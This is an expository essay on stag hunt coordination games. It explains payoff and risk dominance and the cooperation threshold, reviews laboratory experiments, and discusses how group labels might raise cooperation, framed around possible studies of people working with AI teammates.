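# Stag Hunt Games as a Test of Whether People Cooperate More with AI Teammates They See as In-Group

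## The stag hunt and two ways to rank its outcomes

The stag hunt is a two-player game in which each player chooses between a joint project and a safe task. The joint project pays most if both players commit to it, and it pays least to a player who commits alone. The safe task pays a moderate amount whatever the other player does. Philosophers and economists use the game to study trust between people, but it could also be used to study a person's choice between a joint task with an AI system and a safe task alone. Only experiments can determine whether seeing the AI as "one of us" affects that choice, but we can work out from the payoffs alone when it could.

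### From Rousseau's hunters to a payoff table

The name comes from Jean-Jacques Rousseau, who imagined in his *Discourse on the Origin and the Foundations of Inequality Among Men* (1754) how early people picked up the idea of a mutual commitment. In his account, they kept a commitment only as far as some present and tangible interest required. Men hunting a deer knew that each had to stay at his post, but if a hare passed within reach of one of them, he would go after it "without scruple". Rousseau adds, in lines that *How much is convenient to defect?* (2014) reprints in French, that once this hunter had his prey, he cared very little that he had made his companions lose theirs.

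This story needs more detail to define a game. In *The Stag Hunt*, the philosopher Brian Skyrms (2001) listed what the story leaves open: how much a hare is worth next to a share of the deer, how likely the hunt is to succeed if everyone stays put, and whether two hunters might both run after hares. To fill these gaps, Skyrms assumed that each hunter has just two options, that nobody can bring down a deer alone, and that a hunter's chance of catching a hare does not depend on anyone else. Skyrms noted that David Hume's example of two men rowing a boat has the same structure. If both row, both get what they want, but a man who rows alone wastes his effort.

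In *Evolutionary game theory and population dynamics*, a stag is worth 10 units, which two hunters share, and a hare is worth 3. Each hunter therefore gets 5 if both hunt the stag, a hare hunter gets 3, and a hunter who waits for the stag alone gets nothing. The table uses letters instead of these numbers so that it covers any set of payoffs. It shows one player's payoffs, and the partner's table is identical.

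| | Partner chooses stag | Partner chooses hare |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Player chooses stag** | R | S |
| **Player chooses hare** | T | P |

The letters stand for reward, sucker's payoff, temptation and punishment. They come from an older game, the prisoner's dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) also uses them for the stag hunt, but acknowledges that the temptation payoff is not very tempting in that game.

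The game is a stag hunt when R > T ≥ P > S. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, use this ordering with other letters. T and P are often equal, since a hare is a hare whatever the partner does. T can be the larger of the two if a lone hare hunter gains from having no competition. (The Stanford entry is looser and lets T and P fall in either order, so long as both lie between R and S.)

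### Two stable outcomes

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices from which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. In *Non-Cooperative Games*, John Nash (1951) assumed that players act independently, without collaborating or communicating, so an equilibrium has to be stable without any enforceable promise.

The table has two outcomes in which neither player gains by switching alone. If both choose stag, a player who switches to hare drops from R to T. If both choose hare, a player who switches to stag drops from P to S. If one chooses stag and the other hare, both have a reason to switch, because the stag hunter prefers P to S and the hare hunter prefers R to T. So the game has two equilibria in pure strategies, meaning that each player picks one option rather than choosing at random. In a third equilibrium, both players randomise, but Peysakhovich and Lerer set it aside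 as extremely unstable because a slight change in either player's beliefs makes one option strictly better.

The prisoner's dilemma differs from the stag hunt in one inequality. In the usual story, a prosecutor holds two prisoners in separate cells and invites each to confess. If only one confesses, that prisoner goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both get early parole, and if both stay silent, both get token sentences. Staying silent is cooperating and confessing is defecting, and the payoffs rank T > R > P > S. Confessing gives a better outcome whether the accomplice stays silent (T over R) or confesses (P over S), so a prisoner who cares only about the sentence can choose without predicting what the accomplice will do.

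In a stag hunt R is larger than T, so the best reply to a partner who cooperates is to cooperate. A selfish player's best choice depends on what the player expects the partner to do, which is why some writers call the game an assurance game or a trust game. This also makes the game suitable for studying group membership, because learning a partner's group can change a player's best choice even if it changes only the player's expectations.

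Repeating a prisoner's dilemma can turn it into a stag hunt. Skyrms gives an example with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1 and a 0.6 chance of another round after each one. Each player either always defects or retaliates, cooperating until the partner defects and then defecting for good. Over the whole run, two retaliators expect 7.5 each and two constant defectors expect 5 each. When a constant defector meets a retaliator, the defector expects 7 and the retaliator 4. These are the payoffs of a stag hunt, with R = 7.5, T = 7, P = 5 and S = 4. The players still have a problem cooperating after repetition is added, but the problem is now whether they can trust each other to cooperate.

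### Payoff dominance and risk dominance

When a game has two equilibria, the Nash concept alone does not determine which one a player should aim for. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten's *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988) contains two criteria for ranking equilibria.

One equilibrium payoff-dominates another if it gives every player a higher payoff. In a stag hunt, R is always larger than P, so joint stag is the payoff-dominant equilibrium.

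Risk dominance concerns players who know that the outcome should be one of the two equilibria but not which. Eric van Damme (2002), in *Strategic Equilibrium*, explains how Harsanyi and Selten compared the risks. For each equilibrium, they calculated what a player loses by being the only one to leave it, which is R − T at joint stag and P − S at joint hare. They then multiplied the two players' losses at each equilibrium and called the one with the larger product risk-dominant. When both players face the same payoff table, it is enough to compare R − T with P − S.

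There is a more intuitive route to the same answer, and it gives a number that matters for everything an experimenter might want to say about trust. Let p be the player's expected cooperation, that is, the probability the player gives to the partner choosing stag. The expected payoffs are:

Stag: pR + (1 − p)S

Hare: pT + (1 − p)P

Stag is the better choice when its line is larger:

pR + (1 − p)S > pT + (1 − p)P

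Collect the terms with p on one side and the terms with 1 − p on the other:

p(R − T) > (1 − p)(P − S)

The left side is what the player stands to gain by choosing stag if the partner does too, weighted by how likely that is. The right side is the weighted cost of choosing stag alone. Multiply out the right side and move its p term across:

p[(R − T) + (P − S)] > P − S

R is larger than T and P is larger than S, so the bracket is positive and dividing by it leaves the inequality pointing the same way. The threshold is therefore

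p* = (P − S) / ((R − T) + (P − S))

and a player who cares only about expected payoff should choose stag when p is above p*, hare when p is below it, and either when the two are equal.

The threshold p* exceeds one half exactly when P − S is larger than R − T, because P − S is then more than half of the sum in the denominator. This is also the condition for hare to be risk-dominant, so hare is risk-dominant when p* > 1/2, stag is when p* < 1/2, and neither is when p* = 1/2. The risk-dominant choice has the higher expected payoff for a player who has no idea what the partner will do and treats stag and hare as equally likely. Setting p to one half in the expected payoffs gives the Stanford entry's version of the condition, in which hare is risk-dominant when T + P > R + S.

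When a hare is worth the same whatever the other hunter does and a lone stag hunter gets nothing, the threshold is the value of a hare divided by the value of a share in the stag. *Effects of sampling interaction partners and competitors in evolutionary games* (2018) states the resulting rule that stag is risk-dominant as long as a hare is worth less than half a share in the stag. The threshold is 0.6 for the hunters with payoffs of 5 and 3, 0.75 for Skyrms's main example, with payoffs of 4 for joint stag and 3 for a hare, and two thirds for the repeated prisoner's dilemma above.

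The threshold also matters when players learn. Peysakhovich and Lerer consider players who choose the best reply to their current belief about their partner, see what the partner did, and adjust that belief to match more closely. If both start above p*, both choose stag, and seeing this makes each more confident that the other will choose it again. If both start below p*, the same process leads them to joint hare. The higher the threshold, the smaller the range of starting beliefs that lead to joint stag.

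### Two worked games

Suppose a person and a partner each choose between a joint task (stag) and a solo task (hare). In both games below, each player earns 10 points if both choose the joint task, and a player who chooses it alone earns 1. Only the value of the solo task differs.

| | High-hare game | Low-hare game |
| --- | --- | --- |
| R (both stag) | 10 | 10 |
| T (hare against stag) | 7 | 4 |
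| P (both hare) | 6 | 3 |
| S (stag alone) | 1 | 1 |
| Threshold p* | 0.625 | 0.25 |
| Stag's expected payoff at p = 0.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Hare's expected payoff at p = 0.5 | 6.5 | 3.5 |

In the high-hare game, P − S is 5 and R − T is 3, so p* is 5/8. The two rankings disagree here, because joint stag is payoff-dominant but joint hare is risk-dominant. A player who thinks the partner is 60 percent likely to commit should still take the solo task. In the low-hare game, P − S is 2 and R − T is 6, so p* is 2/8. Joint stag now comes first on both rankings, and even a player who thinks the partner will probably back out may do best to commit. Harsanyi and Selten gave priority to payoff dominance when the rankings conflict, but whether real players do the same is disputed.

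The rankings can disagree because they use different comparisons. Payoff dominance compares R with P. Risk dominance depends only on how much a player would lose by switching alone from joint stag or joint hare. For example, adding 5 points to both payoffs in the high-hare game's right-hand column raises P to 11 and S to 6. The threshold is still 0.625 because P − S has not changed, but joint hare now gives a higher payoff than joint stag, so the game is no longer a stag hunt.

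### What risk dominance is not

People often confuse risk dominance with playing it safe. One way to play it safe is to follow the maximin rule, which means choosing the option with the best worst case. The worst case is S for stag and P for hare, and P is larger than S in every stag hunt. A player who follows maximin therefore always chooses hare, in both the high-hare and low-hare games and however large the payoff for joint stag.

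Skyrms distinguishes maximin from risk dominance by describing two hunters. A pessimist, who always expects the worst, hunts hare. A cautious player, who thinks the partner equally likely to hunt stag or hare, also hunts hare when the payoffs are 4, 3, 3 and 0. Their agreement in that game is probably how the confusion starts. In the low-hare game, the cautious player would commit to the joint task and the pessimist would not. *Altruistic behavior pays, or the importance of fluctuations in evolutionary game theory* confuses the two ideas when it calls joint hare risk-dominant because hare has the largest guaranteed minimum payoff, which is the maximin argument. The Stanford entry casts doubt on how useful maximin is here, because it makes sense against an opponent who gains from one's losses, and a partner in a stag hunt does not.

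Risk aversion is a person's preference for a sure amount over a gamble with the same average. It differs from risk dominance, which is a property of the payoff table. In the theory van Damme sets out, players maximise expected payoff, and the derivation of p* does not require them to dislike risk.

The distinction matters because experimenters usually know how much money is at stake but not how much each participant values it. Suppose the points in the worked games are dollars and a player values money at its square root, a common way to model mild risk aversion. That player's personal threshold rises from 0.625 to about 0.74 in the high-hare game and from 0.25 to about 0.39 in the low-hare game. In the low-hare game, the player would still choose stag if they thought the partner was 50% likely to do so. A participant who chooses hare may therefore doubt that the partner will choose stag,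 or may think it fairly likely but dislike risk.

### Groups and group labels

An in-group is a group a person feels they belong to, and an out-group is one they feel they don't belong to. Groups can be as large as a nation, or they can be minimal groups, which experimenters create in the laboratory using a trivial criterion such as a preference between two painters. A group label is information that assigns a partner to a group without changing what the partner does, such as a statement that the partner preferred the same painter as the participant. Reprogramming a computer partner to choose stag more often is not a group label, because it changes the partner's behavior.

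This kind of label doesn't change R, T, P or S, but it could still move a player from hare to stag by raising the player's expectation that the partner will cooperate. For example, a person might put the chance that a partner chooses stag at 0.55 for an out-group partner and 0.70 for an in-group partner. In the high-hare game, the threshold of 0.625 falls between those beliefs, so the person chooses stag only with the in-group partner. In the low-hare game, both beliefs are far above the threshold of 0.25, so the person chooses stag with either partner. An experimenter who ran only the low-hare game would see no effect of the label and might wrongly conclude that the person expected the same of both partners.

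The label could also work by making the player care what happens to the partner. Peysakhovich and Lerer call players prosocial if they maximise a weighted average of both players' payoffs, and prove that more prosociality in either player widens the range of beliefs from which play settles on joint stag. In the high-hare game, a person who weights both players' points equally values either mismatched outcome at 4, the average of 7 and 1. That person's threshold falls from 0.625 to 0.25, so he or she can choose stag without expecting more cooperation from the partner than before. Because greater trust could also lead a player to choose stag, an experimenter who wants to know which change a label produced has to measure expected cooperation as well as choices.

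## Do people choose the better outcome or the safer one?

Payoff dominance and risk dominance can favor different choices, as they do in the high-hare game. Game theorists have long argued about which criterion should prevail, and one of the most prominent changed his mind. In laboratory experiments, a majority of players usually choose stag in the first round. Whether they keep choosing it depends mostly on the threshold p* and on how many others chose it too.

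### The case for the better outcome

Harsanyi and Selten put payoff dominance first because they were describing fully rational players. Each player can see that both do better if both choose stag, and each knows that the other can see this too. They argued that such players should trust each other to choose stag, which leaves them no need to compare risks.

If Ann and Bob each look only for the best reply to the other's choice, nothing in their reasoning favours either equilibrium, so this trust has to come from something else.

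Robert Sugden, in *Thinking as a Team* (1993), and Michael Bacharach, in *Beyond Individual Choice* (2006), proposed that people sometimes use team reasoning, in which Ann asks "what should we do?" instead of "what should I do, given what Bob will do?" She ranks the four possible pairs of choices, finds joint stag at the top, and does her part in it. Team reasoning differs from altruism because an altruist who cares about Bob's payoff as much as her own still has to guess what Bob will do, and two altruists can get stuck at joint hare.

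Bacharach also considered players who are unsure whether their partner reasons as a team member. Suppose each player does so with probability ω and otherwise chooses hare. If team reasoners choose stag, the average payoff per player is

ω²R + ω(1 − ω)(S + T) + (1 − ω)²P

and they should choose stag if this is more than P, which both players get if team reasoners choose hare too. In the high-hare game, the condition works out to ω > 0.5, compared with an individual reasoner's threshold of 0.625. In the low-hare game, it is ω > 0.125, compared with 0.25. Team reasoning therefore favours the stag even among people who doubt each other, though not without limit.

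Sugden is stricter than Bacharach about when a person has reason to play their part, and requires some assurance that the others will play theirs. Bacharach proposed that people ask the "we" question when they identify with a group, and experiments on group membership can test this.

### The case for the safer outcome

Harsanyi later stopped giving priority to payoff dominance. In *A New Theory of Equilibrium Selection for Games with Complete Information* (1995), he relied on risk dominance alone. By then, theorists in two other lines of work had derived risk dominance without assuming it.

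The first is the theory of global games, which Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme set out in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (1993). They asked what happens when players are slightly unsure of the payoffs. Suppose hunting stag together earns each player 10, hunting stag alone earns 0, and hunting hare earns x whatever the partner does. Each player has a private, slightly inaccurate estimate of x and knows that the partner does too. The true value of x could lie anywhere in a wide range that extends from below 0 to above 10.

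A hunter who estimates the hare's value at more than 10 takes the hare, because even a shared stag is worth only 10. A hunter whose estimate is exactly 10 also takes the hare. The partner's estimate is as likely to be above 10 as below it, so the partner will choose stag with a probability of at most one half, which makes stag worth at most 5 on average. A hunter with an estimate just below 10 must then allow for a partner who takes the hare at 10, so the same reasoning applies. It can be repeated for lower and lower estimates down to 5, where a one-half chance that the partner chooses stag is just enough to make stag worthwhile.

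The same argument also works upward from low estimates. A hunter whose estimate is below 0 chooses stag. At an estimate of exactly 0, the partner is at least 50% likely to choose stag, so stag is worth at least 5. Repeating this reasoning extends the choice of stag to higher estimates, up to 5. Hunters therefore choose stag when x is below 5 and hare when it is above 5. With these payoffs p* is x/10, so they switch where p* is one half. This holds however small the errors in their estimates are, as long as there are some. But it requires each hunter to follow a long chain of reasoning about the other's reasoning, and to believe that the other follows it too.

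The second line of theory assumes that players do hardly any reasoning. Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob's *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (1993) and Peyton Young's *The Evolution of Conventions* (1993) model populations whose members usually choose the best reply to what others did recently but occasionally make a mistake. If 100 people play the high-hare game and all hunt hare, about 63 must switch to stag by mistake at the same time before stag becomes the best reply, whereas about 38 mistakes are enough to move them from all hunting stag to hunting hare. When mistakes are rare and independent, 38 at once is much more likely than 63, so in the long run the population spends almost all its time at joint hare, the risk-dominant equilibrium.

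The requirement that the group play "long enough" is a serious limitation. If each person errs 1% of the time, 38 of 100 people will not err at once within a human lifetime. For a group that plays a few dozen rounds, whether it starts above or below p* matters far more.

### Promises

Robert Aumann argued in *Nash Equilibria Are Not Self-Enforcing* (1990) that even if two hunters can talk first and agree to hunt the stag, their agreement may be worthless. In his example, R is 9, T is 8, P is 7 and S is 0, so p* is 0.875. Suppose Ann promises Bob that she will choose stag. If she means it, she wants Bob to choose stag too, because she then gets 9 instead of 0. If she plans to choose hare, she still wants Bob to choose stag, because she then gets 8 instead of 7. She would make the promise in either case, so Bob learns nothing from it.

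The argument depends on T being larger than P, as it is in both the high-hare and low-hare games. If T equals P, a hare hunter does not care what the partner does and gains nothing by lying. If T is smaller than P, a hare hunter wants the partner to choose hare too, and a false promise of stag would backfire. (The second case falls outside the ordering T ≥ P used above, but many experimenters include it, and the formula for p* still holds.)

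*Communication in Coordination Games* (Cooper, DeJong and colleagues, 1992) found that two-way messages led players to joint stag, while one-way messages did not always do so. This is good evidence that talk helps, but it does not test Aumann's argument, because T and P were equal in that stag hunt. *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?* (Kenneth Clark, Stephen Kay and Martin Sefton, 2001) did test it, and found that agreements were more fragile when T was larger than P. But *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Gary Charness, 2000), also with T larger than P, found that one-way messages often led to joint stag, at least when players sent the message before deciding what to do.

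One explanation is that most people do not reason as far ahead as Aumann's players do. *When Does Communication Improve Coordination?* (Ellingsen and Östling, 2009) models inexperienced players who think only a limited number of steps ahead. In symmetric games with two players and two choices, the model predicts that one-way messages sometimes make players more likely to reach an equilibrium and never make them less likely to. Aumann's argument is sound for the players he described, but it is a poor guide to how much promises help ordinary people coordinate.

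### Four games with the same threshold

When Cooper and colleagues did not allow messages, almost all their players ended up choosing hare. Joint stag paid 1,000 points, hare paid 800 and stag alone paid nothing, which gives a p* of 0.8. Participants played 22 rounds with changing partners. *Coordination in stag hunt games* (Silva, 2024), which compiles results from ten experiments, reports that the average share choosing stag in this one fell from 57% in the first round to 3% in the last.

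In *Optimization Incentives and Coordination Failure in Laboratory Stag Hunt Games* (2001), Raymond Battalio, Larry Samuelson and John Van Huyck kept the same threshold across three games but varied how much players lost by choosing wrongly. Each game had 64 people in groups of eight, who played 75 rounds with random partners from their group.

| Game | R | T | P | S | p* | Stag, first round | Stag, last round |
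| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cooper and colleagues | 1,000 | 800 | 800 | 0 | 0.8 | 57% | 3% |
| Battalio and colleagues, low cost | 45 | 42 | 12 | 0 | 0.8 | 64% | 44% |
| Battalio and colleagues, medium cost | 45 | 40 | 20 | 0 | 0.8 | 70% | 25% |
| Battalio and colleagues, high cost | 45 | 35 | 40 | 0 | 0.8 | 53% | 5% |

A player who chooses the wrong option loses, on average, (R − T) + (P − S) multiplied by the distance between the player's belief p and the threshold p*. Battalio and colleagues called (R − T) + (P − S) the optimisation premium. A player who believes the other will choose stag with probability 0.6 should choose hare in all three games. Choosing stag instead loses that player an average of 3 points in the low-premium game, 5 in the medium-premium game and 10 in the high-premium game. Battalio and colleagues reasoned that people learn faster when they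 lose more by making mistakes, and the groups with more at stake did end up choosing stag less often.

But the three games also differ in other ways. Joint stag beats joint hare by 33 points in the low-cost game and by only 5 in the high-cost game. Hare is also much safer in the high-cost game, where it pays 35 or 40, than in the low-cost game, where it pays 42 or 12. A follow-up, *Optimization incentive and relative riskiness in experimental coordination games*, separated the effect of the premium from that of hare's safety, which it measured by comparing the spread of hare's payoffs with the spread of stag's. Raising the premium alone had no effect on choices, but making hare relatively safer sharply increased the share of players who chose it. So the cost of mistakes probably did not drive the original result.

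That still leaves open whether people also respond to how much more joint stag pays than joint hare. Silva discusses two games that nearly isolate this effect. They have the same p* of about 0.54, the same premium and the same relative spread of payoffs, but the difference between joint stag and joint hare is about 1 point in one and about 70 in the other. In the first game, 64% chose stag in round 1 and 50% in round 75. In the second, the share rose from 81% to 88%. Risk dominance favours hare equally in both games, so it cannot explain the gap. However, the experiment had only eight groups, and of the four that played the first game, one settled on stag, one almost entirely on hare, and two split about evenly.

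Schmidt, Shupp and colleagues (2003), in *Playing safe in coordination games*, reached the opposite conclusion about the prize. Changes in risk dominance affected choices significantly, while changes in the level of payoff dominance did not. Their 160 participants played one of four games for eight rounds, two with a p* of 0.5 and two with a p* of 0.75. The two games at 0.5 are the same game with the points rescaled, so comparing them could only reveal an effect of the units. The two at 0.75 differ in structure. In the one where joint stag had the larger relative lead, only 20% chose stag by the eighth round, which suggests the prize did not have a strong effect.

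Repeated play makes these results harder to interpret, because players respond to their partners' past choices as well as to the payoffs. In *To Catch a Stag*, Jagau (2024) avoided this by giving players no feedback between choices, and measured payoff dominance and risk dominance separately. Each had a significant, independent effect on players' choices. This is probably the best evidence on one-off choices, and it means a theory based on either criterion alone is incomplete.

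### A gradual slope or a switch at one half

If people followed risk dominance, nearly everyone would choose stag when p* is below one half and hare when it is above. Testing this requires many games with different thresholds, but the early experiments offered few. In *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games*, Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim (2020) gathered the raw data from eight of these experiments. Stag was risk-dominant in only two of the 18 treatments, and nearly three quarters of the treatments had a p* between two thirds and 0.8.

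They therefore ran their own experiment. Seventy students at Brown University played 16 stag hunts at once in each of 15 rounds, never meeting the same partner twice. Players always earned 90 points each if both chose stag and 60 each if both chose hare. Only T and S varied. At the end, the experimenters picked one game from one round at random and paid the students $35 per 100 points earned in it. Each cell below gives p*, followed by the share of students choosing stag in the first and last rounds.

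| | S = 40 | S = 30 | S = 20 | S = 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **T = 25** | 0.24: 84% → 97% | 0.32: 81% → 96% | 0.38: 73% → 91% | 0.43: 63% → 57% |
| **T = 45** | 0.31: 84% → 96% | 0.40: 74% → 80% | 0.47: 59% → 40% | 0.53: 43% → 19% |
| **T = 65** | 0.44: 73% → 84% | 0.55: 56% → 36% | 0.62: 47% → 20% | 0.67: 44% → 10% |
| **T = 85** | 0.80: 60% → 50% | 0.86: 51% → 21% | 0.89: 39% → 11% | 0.91: 40% → 9% |

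In the first round, the share of people choosing stag fell gradually from 84% at the lowest thresholds to about 40% at the highest, with no jump at a threshold of one half. A majority chose stag in 11 of the 16 games, including three in which hare was risk-dominant.

By the last round, the slope is much steeper in the middle. At least 80% of players chose stag in every game with a threshold up to 0.40, but no more than 36% did in any game with a threshold between 0.53 and 0.67. By then, risk dominance was a good rough guide to what experienced players chose in this experiment. Most players chose stag in seven of the eight games where it was risk-dominant and in none of the other eight. Because there are exceptions, Dal Bó and colleagues rightly conclude that risk dominance is neither necessary nor sufficient for most people to choose stag.

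The clearest exception is the game with a threshold of 0.80, where half the players still chose stag in the last round, five times the share in the 0.67 game. A player who chose stag alone in the 0.80 game got 40 points, 20 fewer than if both players had chosen hare. In the 0.67 game, the difference was 50 points. Players may have paid more attention to how much they could lose by choosing stag alone than to how little they gained by matching a partner's stag, although the threshold depends on both.

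The format also mattered a great deal. Dal Bó and colleagues gave 134 other students only one of the 16 games, with a p* of either 0.40 or 0.62. In both games, these students chose stag more often than those who had played the same game alongside the 15 others. In the 0.62 game, stag could even become more common with experience, although hare was risk-dominant. Adding three more options to each game did not remove the difference, so the number of choices within a game is probably not the reason. The neighbouring games on the screen may be part of the reason, since in the first round people chose stag more often in a game surrounded by games with low thresholds.

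Choices were also only loosely tied to p* in the earlier experiments, which likewise used one game at a time. Among games with a p* of 0.8, the share choosing stag in the eighth round ranged from 13% to 71%. Part of this spread seems to come from how players were matched, since stag was more common where the same two people were likely to meet more often. An experimenter who runs a single game with a threshold somewhat above one half should therefore not assume that the payoffs alone will lead nearly everyone to choose hare.

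### First choices and later ones

Silva's compilation covers 182 sessions of games in which hare was risk-dominant or tied with stag. In the first round, at least half the players chose stag in 77% of sessions. In the last round, at least half chose hare in 71% of sessions. The average share choosing stag fell from 61% to 37%. People seem to start out hoping for the better outcome, then switch to the safer choice when enough of their partners choose hare.

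Under Peysakhovich and Lerer's learning process, the share of players choosing stag should grow if it starts above p* and shrink if it starts below. The average share moved in the predicted direction in 13 of Dal Bó and colleagues' 16 games. In the other three, where p* was between 0.43 and 0.55, the share started above p* but fell. The same rule explains why stag declined in all three of Battalio and colleagues' games. Between 53% and 70% of players began with stag, a majority but less than the 80% needed to make it the better choice.

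This rule draws on both sides of the theoretical dispute. The appeal of the better outcome helps explain why so many people start with stag, and the threshold then determines whether enough of them do so for stag to last. The rule also means that small differences at the start can grow. In the game with a p* of 0.43, one of Dal Bó and colleagues' sessions reached more than 90% stag while another, with identical payoffs and instructions, fell below 20%. Anything that raises first-round expectations, such as a promise or a group label, could therefore have a much larger effect in the tenth round than in the first.

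Silva proposes a different predictor, relative salience, which compares how much joint stag's payoff stands out with how much hare's safety does. It predicted choices better than p* and several other measures. But it was no longer a significant predictor when the two were within 5% of each other, which is where a predictor is most needed. Silva also found that stag needs a bigger advantage than hare does for players to favor it. On average, stag's payoff had to be more than 15% more salient than hare's safety before at least half the players kept choosing stag.

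People can also learn a habit of choosing stag that carries over between similar stag hunts, but not to a prisoner's dilemma. Cooper and Van Huyck (2017) had people play a series of similar but not identical stag hunts, and when a convention emerged, it was joint stag, as Rankin, Van Huyck and Battalio had found earlier. In Duffy and Fehr (2014), *Equilibrium Selection in Similar Repeated Games*, players who had learned to cooperate in a repeated stag hunt did not carry this over to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and players who had learned to defect in the prisoner's dilemma did not carry that over to the stag hunt. When people played both games with the same partner, Laferrière, Montez and colleagues found in *Interplay of Cooperation and Coordination in Indefinitely Repeated Games* that they occasionally punished the partner's behaviour in one game by their choice in the other, which destabilised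 both.

*Inefficient Learning Leads to Efficient Coordination* (2026) suggests that learning too quickly can also be a problem. It simulated pairs of players who did not know the payoffs, started by choosing at random, and then favoured whatever had paid off. When a shared stag was worth four times as much as a hare, the fastest learners settled on joint stag only half the time. Very slow learners did so in about 90% of runs, and a moderate rate of random errors also helped. The fast learners tended to settle on hare before both had happened to try stag together, even though stag was both the better outcome and the risk-dominant one at these payoffs (p* = 0.25). Participants in the experiments above could read the payoff table, so this result matters more for people who have to discover what a partnership is worth by trying it.

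### Why some people choose hare

To test whether players choose hare because they dislike risk, Dal Bó and colleagues paid another 70 students in lottery tickets. A player who earned 60 points got a 60% chance of winning 35 dollars. Each extra point adds the same amount to the chance of winning, so even a player who dislikes risk should maximise expected points. If risk aversion explained the hare choices, these students should have chosen stag more often than the first group. Their choices differed significantly from the first group's in only three of 16 games in the first round and in none by the last. This suggests that dislike of risk is not the main reason for choosing hare, although the method only works if people treat probabilities sensibly.

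Doubt about the partner fits the evidence better. Jagau asked players what they expected others to do, and their answers varied widely. These differences explained the players' reactions to risk dominance and most of their reactions to payoff dominance. People seem to choose stag more often for a bigger prize largely because they expect their partner to do the same. This leaves a smaller role for team reasoning, at least among strangers in a laboratory, although a team reasoner would presumably also expect a like-minded partner to choose stag more often. Jagau found only minor signs that players cared about the partner's payoff or assumed that others would choose as they did.

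Some people also seem to tolerate this kind of doubt better than others. *Coordination and Cooperation* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2025) found that people who chose stag in a simple stag hunt were significantly more likely to cooperate in indefinitely repeated games, although earlier researchers had found few personal traits that predicted such cooperation. A study that pairs two groups of participants with different kinds of partner therefore has to assign people to partners at random. Otherwise, one group could include more people who usually choose stag, and the difference could be mistaken for an effect of the partner.

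## Do people choose the stag more often with members of their own group?

People usually choose the stag more often with members of their own group, but the difference is modest, and some experiments showed none. In the most direct test so far, 78% of participants chose stag with a partner from their own group, compared with 66% with a partner from another group. All of this evidence comes from games between people. Researchers disagree about how a group label changes a player's thinking, and the answer affects which games should show a difference.

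### Expecting more or caring more

One theory is that a group label raises the cooperation a player expects from their partner, and another is that it lowers p* by making the partner's payoff matter more to the player.

The psychologist Toshio Yamagishi and his colleagues developed the main theory of the expectation route, bounded generalized reciprocity. Reciprocity is "generalized" when someone other than the recipient returns a favour, and "bounded" when this happens only inside a group. According to the theory, people evolved in groups that worked this way and now treat any group as if it did, even one an experimenter has just made up. They expect fellow members to cooperate, and they cooperate themselves because a group may shut out a member with a bad reputation. People in other groups and strangers are both outside the system, so the theory gives no reason to treat a member of another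 group worse than a stranger.

The preference route comes from the social identity theory of Henri Tajfel and John Turner. Imada, Ito and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperation and crossed categorization in a minimal group context*, explain how it applies to cooperation. People who identify with a group start to see themselves and the other members as interchangeable, and then value the others' payoffs much as they value their own. On this view, people who identify more strongly with a group should cooperate more with its members, whatever they expect in return. (Tajfel did not make that last prediction himself. Later writers derived it from his approach.)

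We can calculate how caring about the partner affects the threshold. Suppose each player gets 200 if both choose stag, a player who chooses hare gets 100 whatever the partner does, and a player who chooses stag alone gets nothing. A player who cares about the partner values each outcome at his or her own payoff plus w times the partner's.

| Outcome | Own payoff | Partner's payoff | Value to the player |
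| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both choose stag (R) | 200 | 200 | 200 + 200w |
| Hare against stag (T) | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Both choose hare (P) | 100 | 100 | 100 + 100w |
| Stag alone (S) | 0 | 100 | 100w |

P − S is still 100, because a partner who chooses hare gets 100 regardless. But R − T grows from 100 to 100 + 200w, because a player who deserts a stag hunter now minds the partner's loss. The threshold is therefore

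p* = 100 / (100 + 100 + 200w) = 1 / (2 + 2w)

The threshold is 0.50 when w is 0 and 0.40 when w is 0.25. Even a player who values both payoffs equally (w = 1) should choose hare if the partner is less than 25% likely to choose stag.

There is good evidence that group labels can change people's preferences. In *Group Identity and Social Preferences*, Chen and Li (2008) put people into groups in the laboratory and estimated how much weight they gave to another person's payoff. With an in-group partner, participants showed 47% more charity when they were ahead and 93% less envy when they were behind. Both changes favour the stag, because more charity makes it less appealing to get ahead by hunting hare while the partner hunts stag, and less envy makes it easier to accept falling behind when the roles are reversed.

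Suppose instead that a label changes only expectations. Without it, people's estimates of the probability that their partner will choose stag are spread evenly from 0.3 to 0.9, and the label adds 0.1 to each estimate. The share who should choose stag is the share whose estimate is above the threshold.

| Threshold p* | Stag without the label | Stag with the label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 100% | 100% |
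| 0.5 | 67% | 83% |
| 0.8 | 17% | 33% |

The label raises expectations by the same amount in every row, but when p* is 0.2 it changes nobody's choice, because even the most doubtful person's expectation was already above 0.2. A label can change choices only when p* is close enough to some people's expectations for the label to raise them past it.

The two explanations are hard to separate because both can produce the same increase in stag choices. In the example, if the label doesn't change beliefs but gives everyone a w of 0.25, the threshold falls from 0.5 to 0.4, and the share choosing stag again rises from 67% to 83%.

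### Does the partner have to know?

*Ingroup Favoritism and Outgroup Non-Cooperation in a Stag Hunt Coordination Game* (Imagawa, Nishina and colleagues, 2026) describes a 1997 experiment in which Nobuhito Jin and Yamagishi found a way to distinguish between the two explanations. Participants played a prisoner's dilemma with an in-group partner. In one condition, both players knew that they belonged to the same group. In the other, only the participant knew.

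If the label makes Ann care about Bob, it should affect her choice even when Bob doesn't know which group she is in. But if it only makes her expect his help, it should have no effect in that case, because Bob has no reason to treat her as a fellow member. Jin and Yamagishi found in-group favouritism only when both players knew each other's group. When only the participant knew, cooperation with in-group partners did not differ significantly from cooperation with out-group partners.

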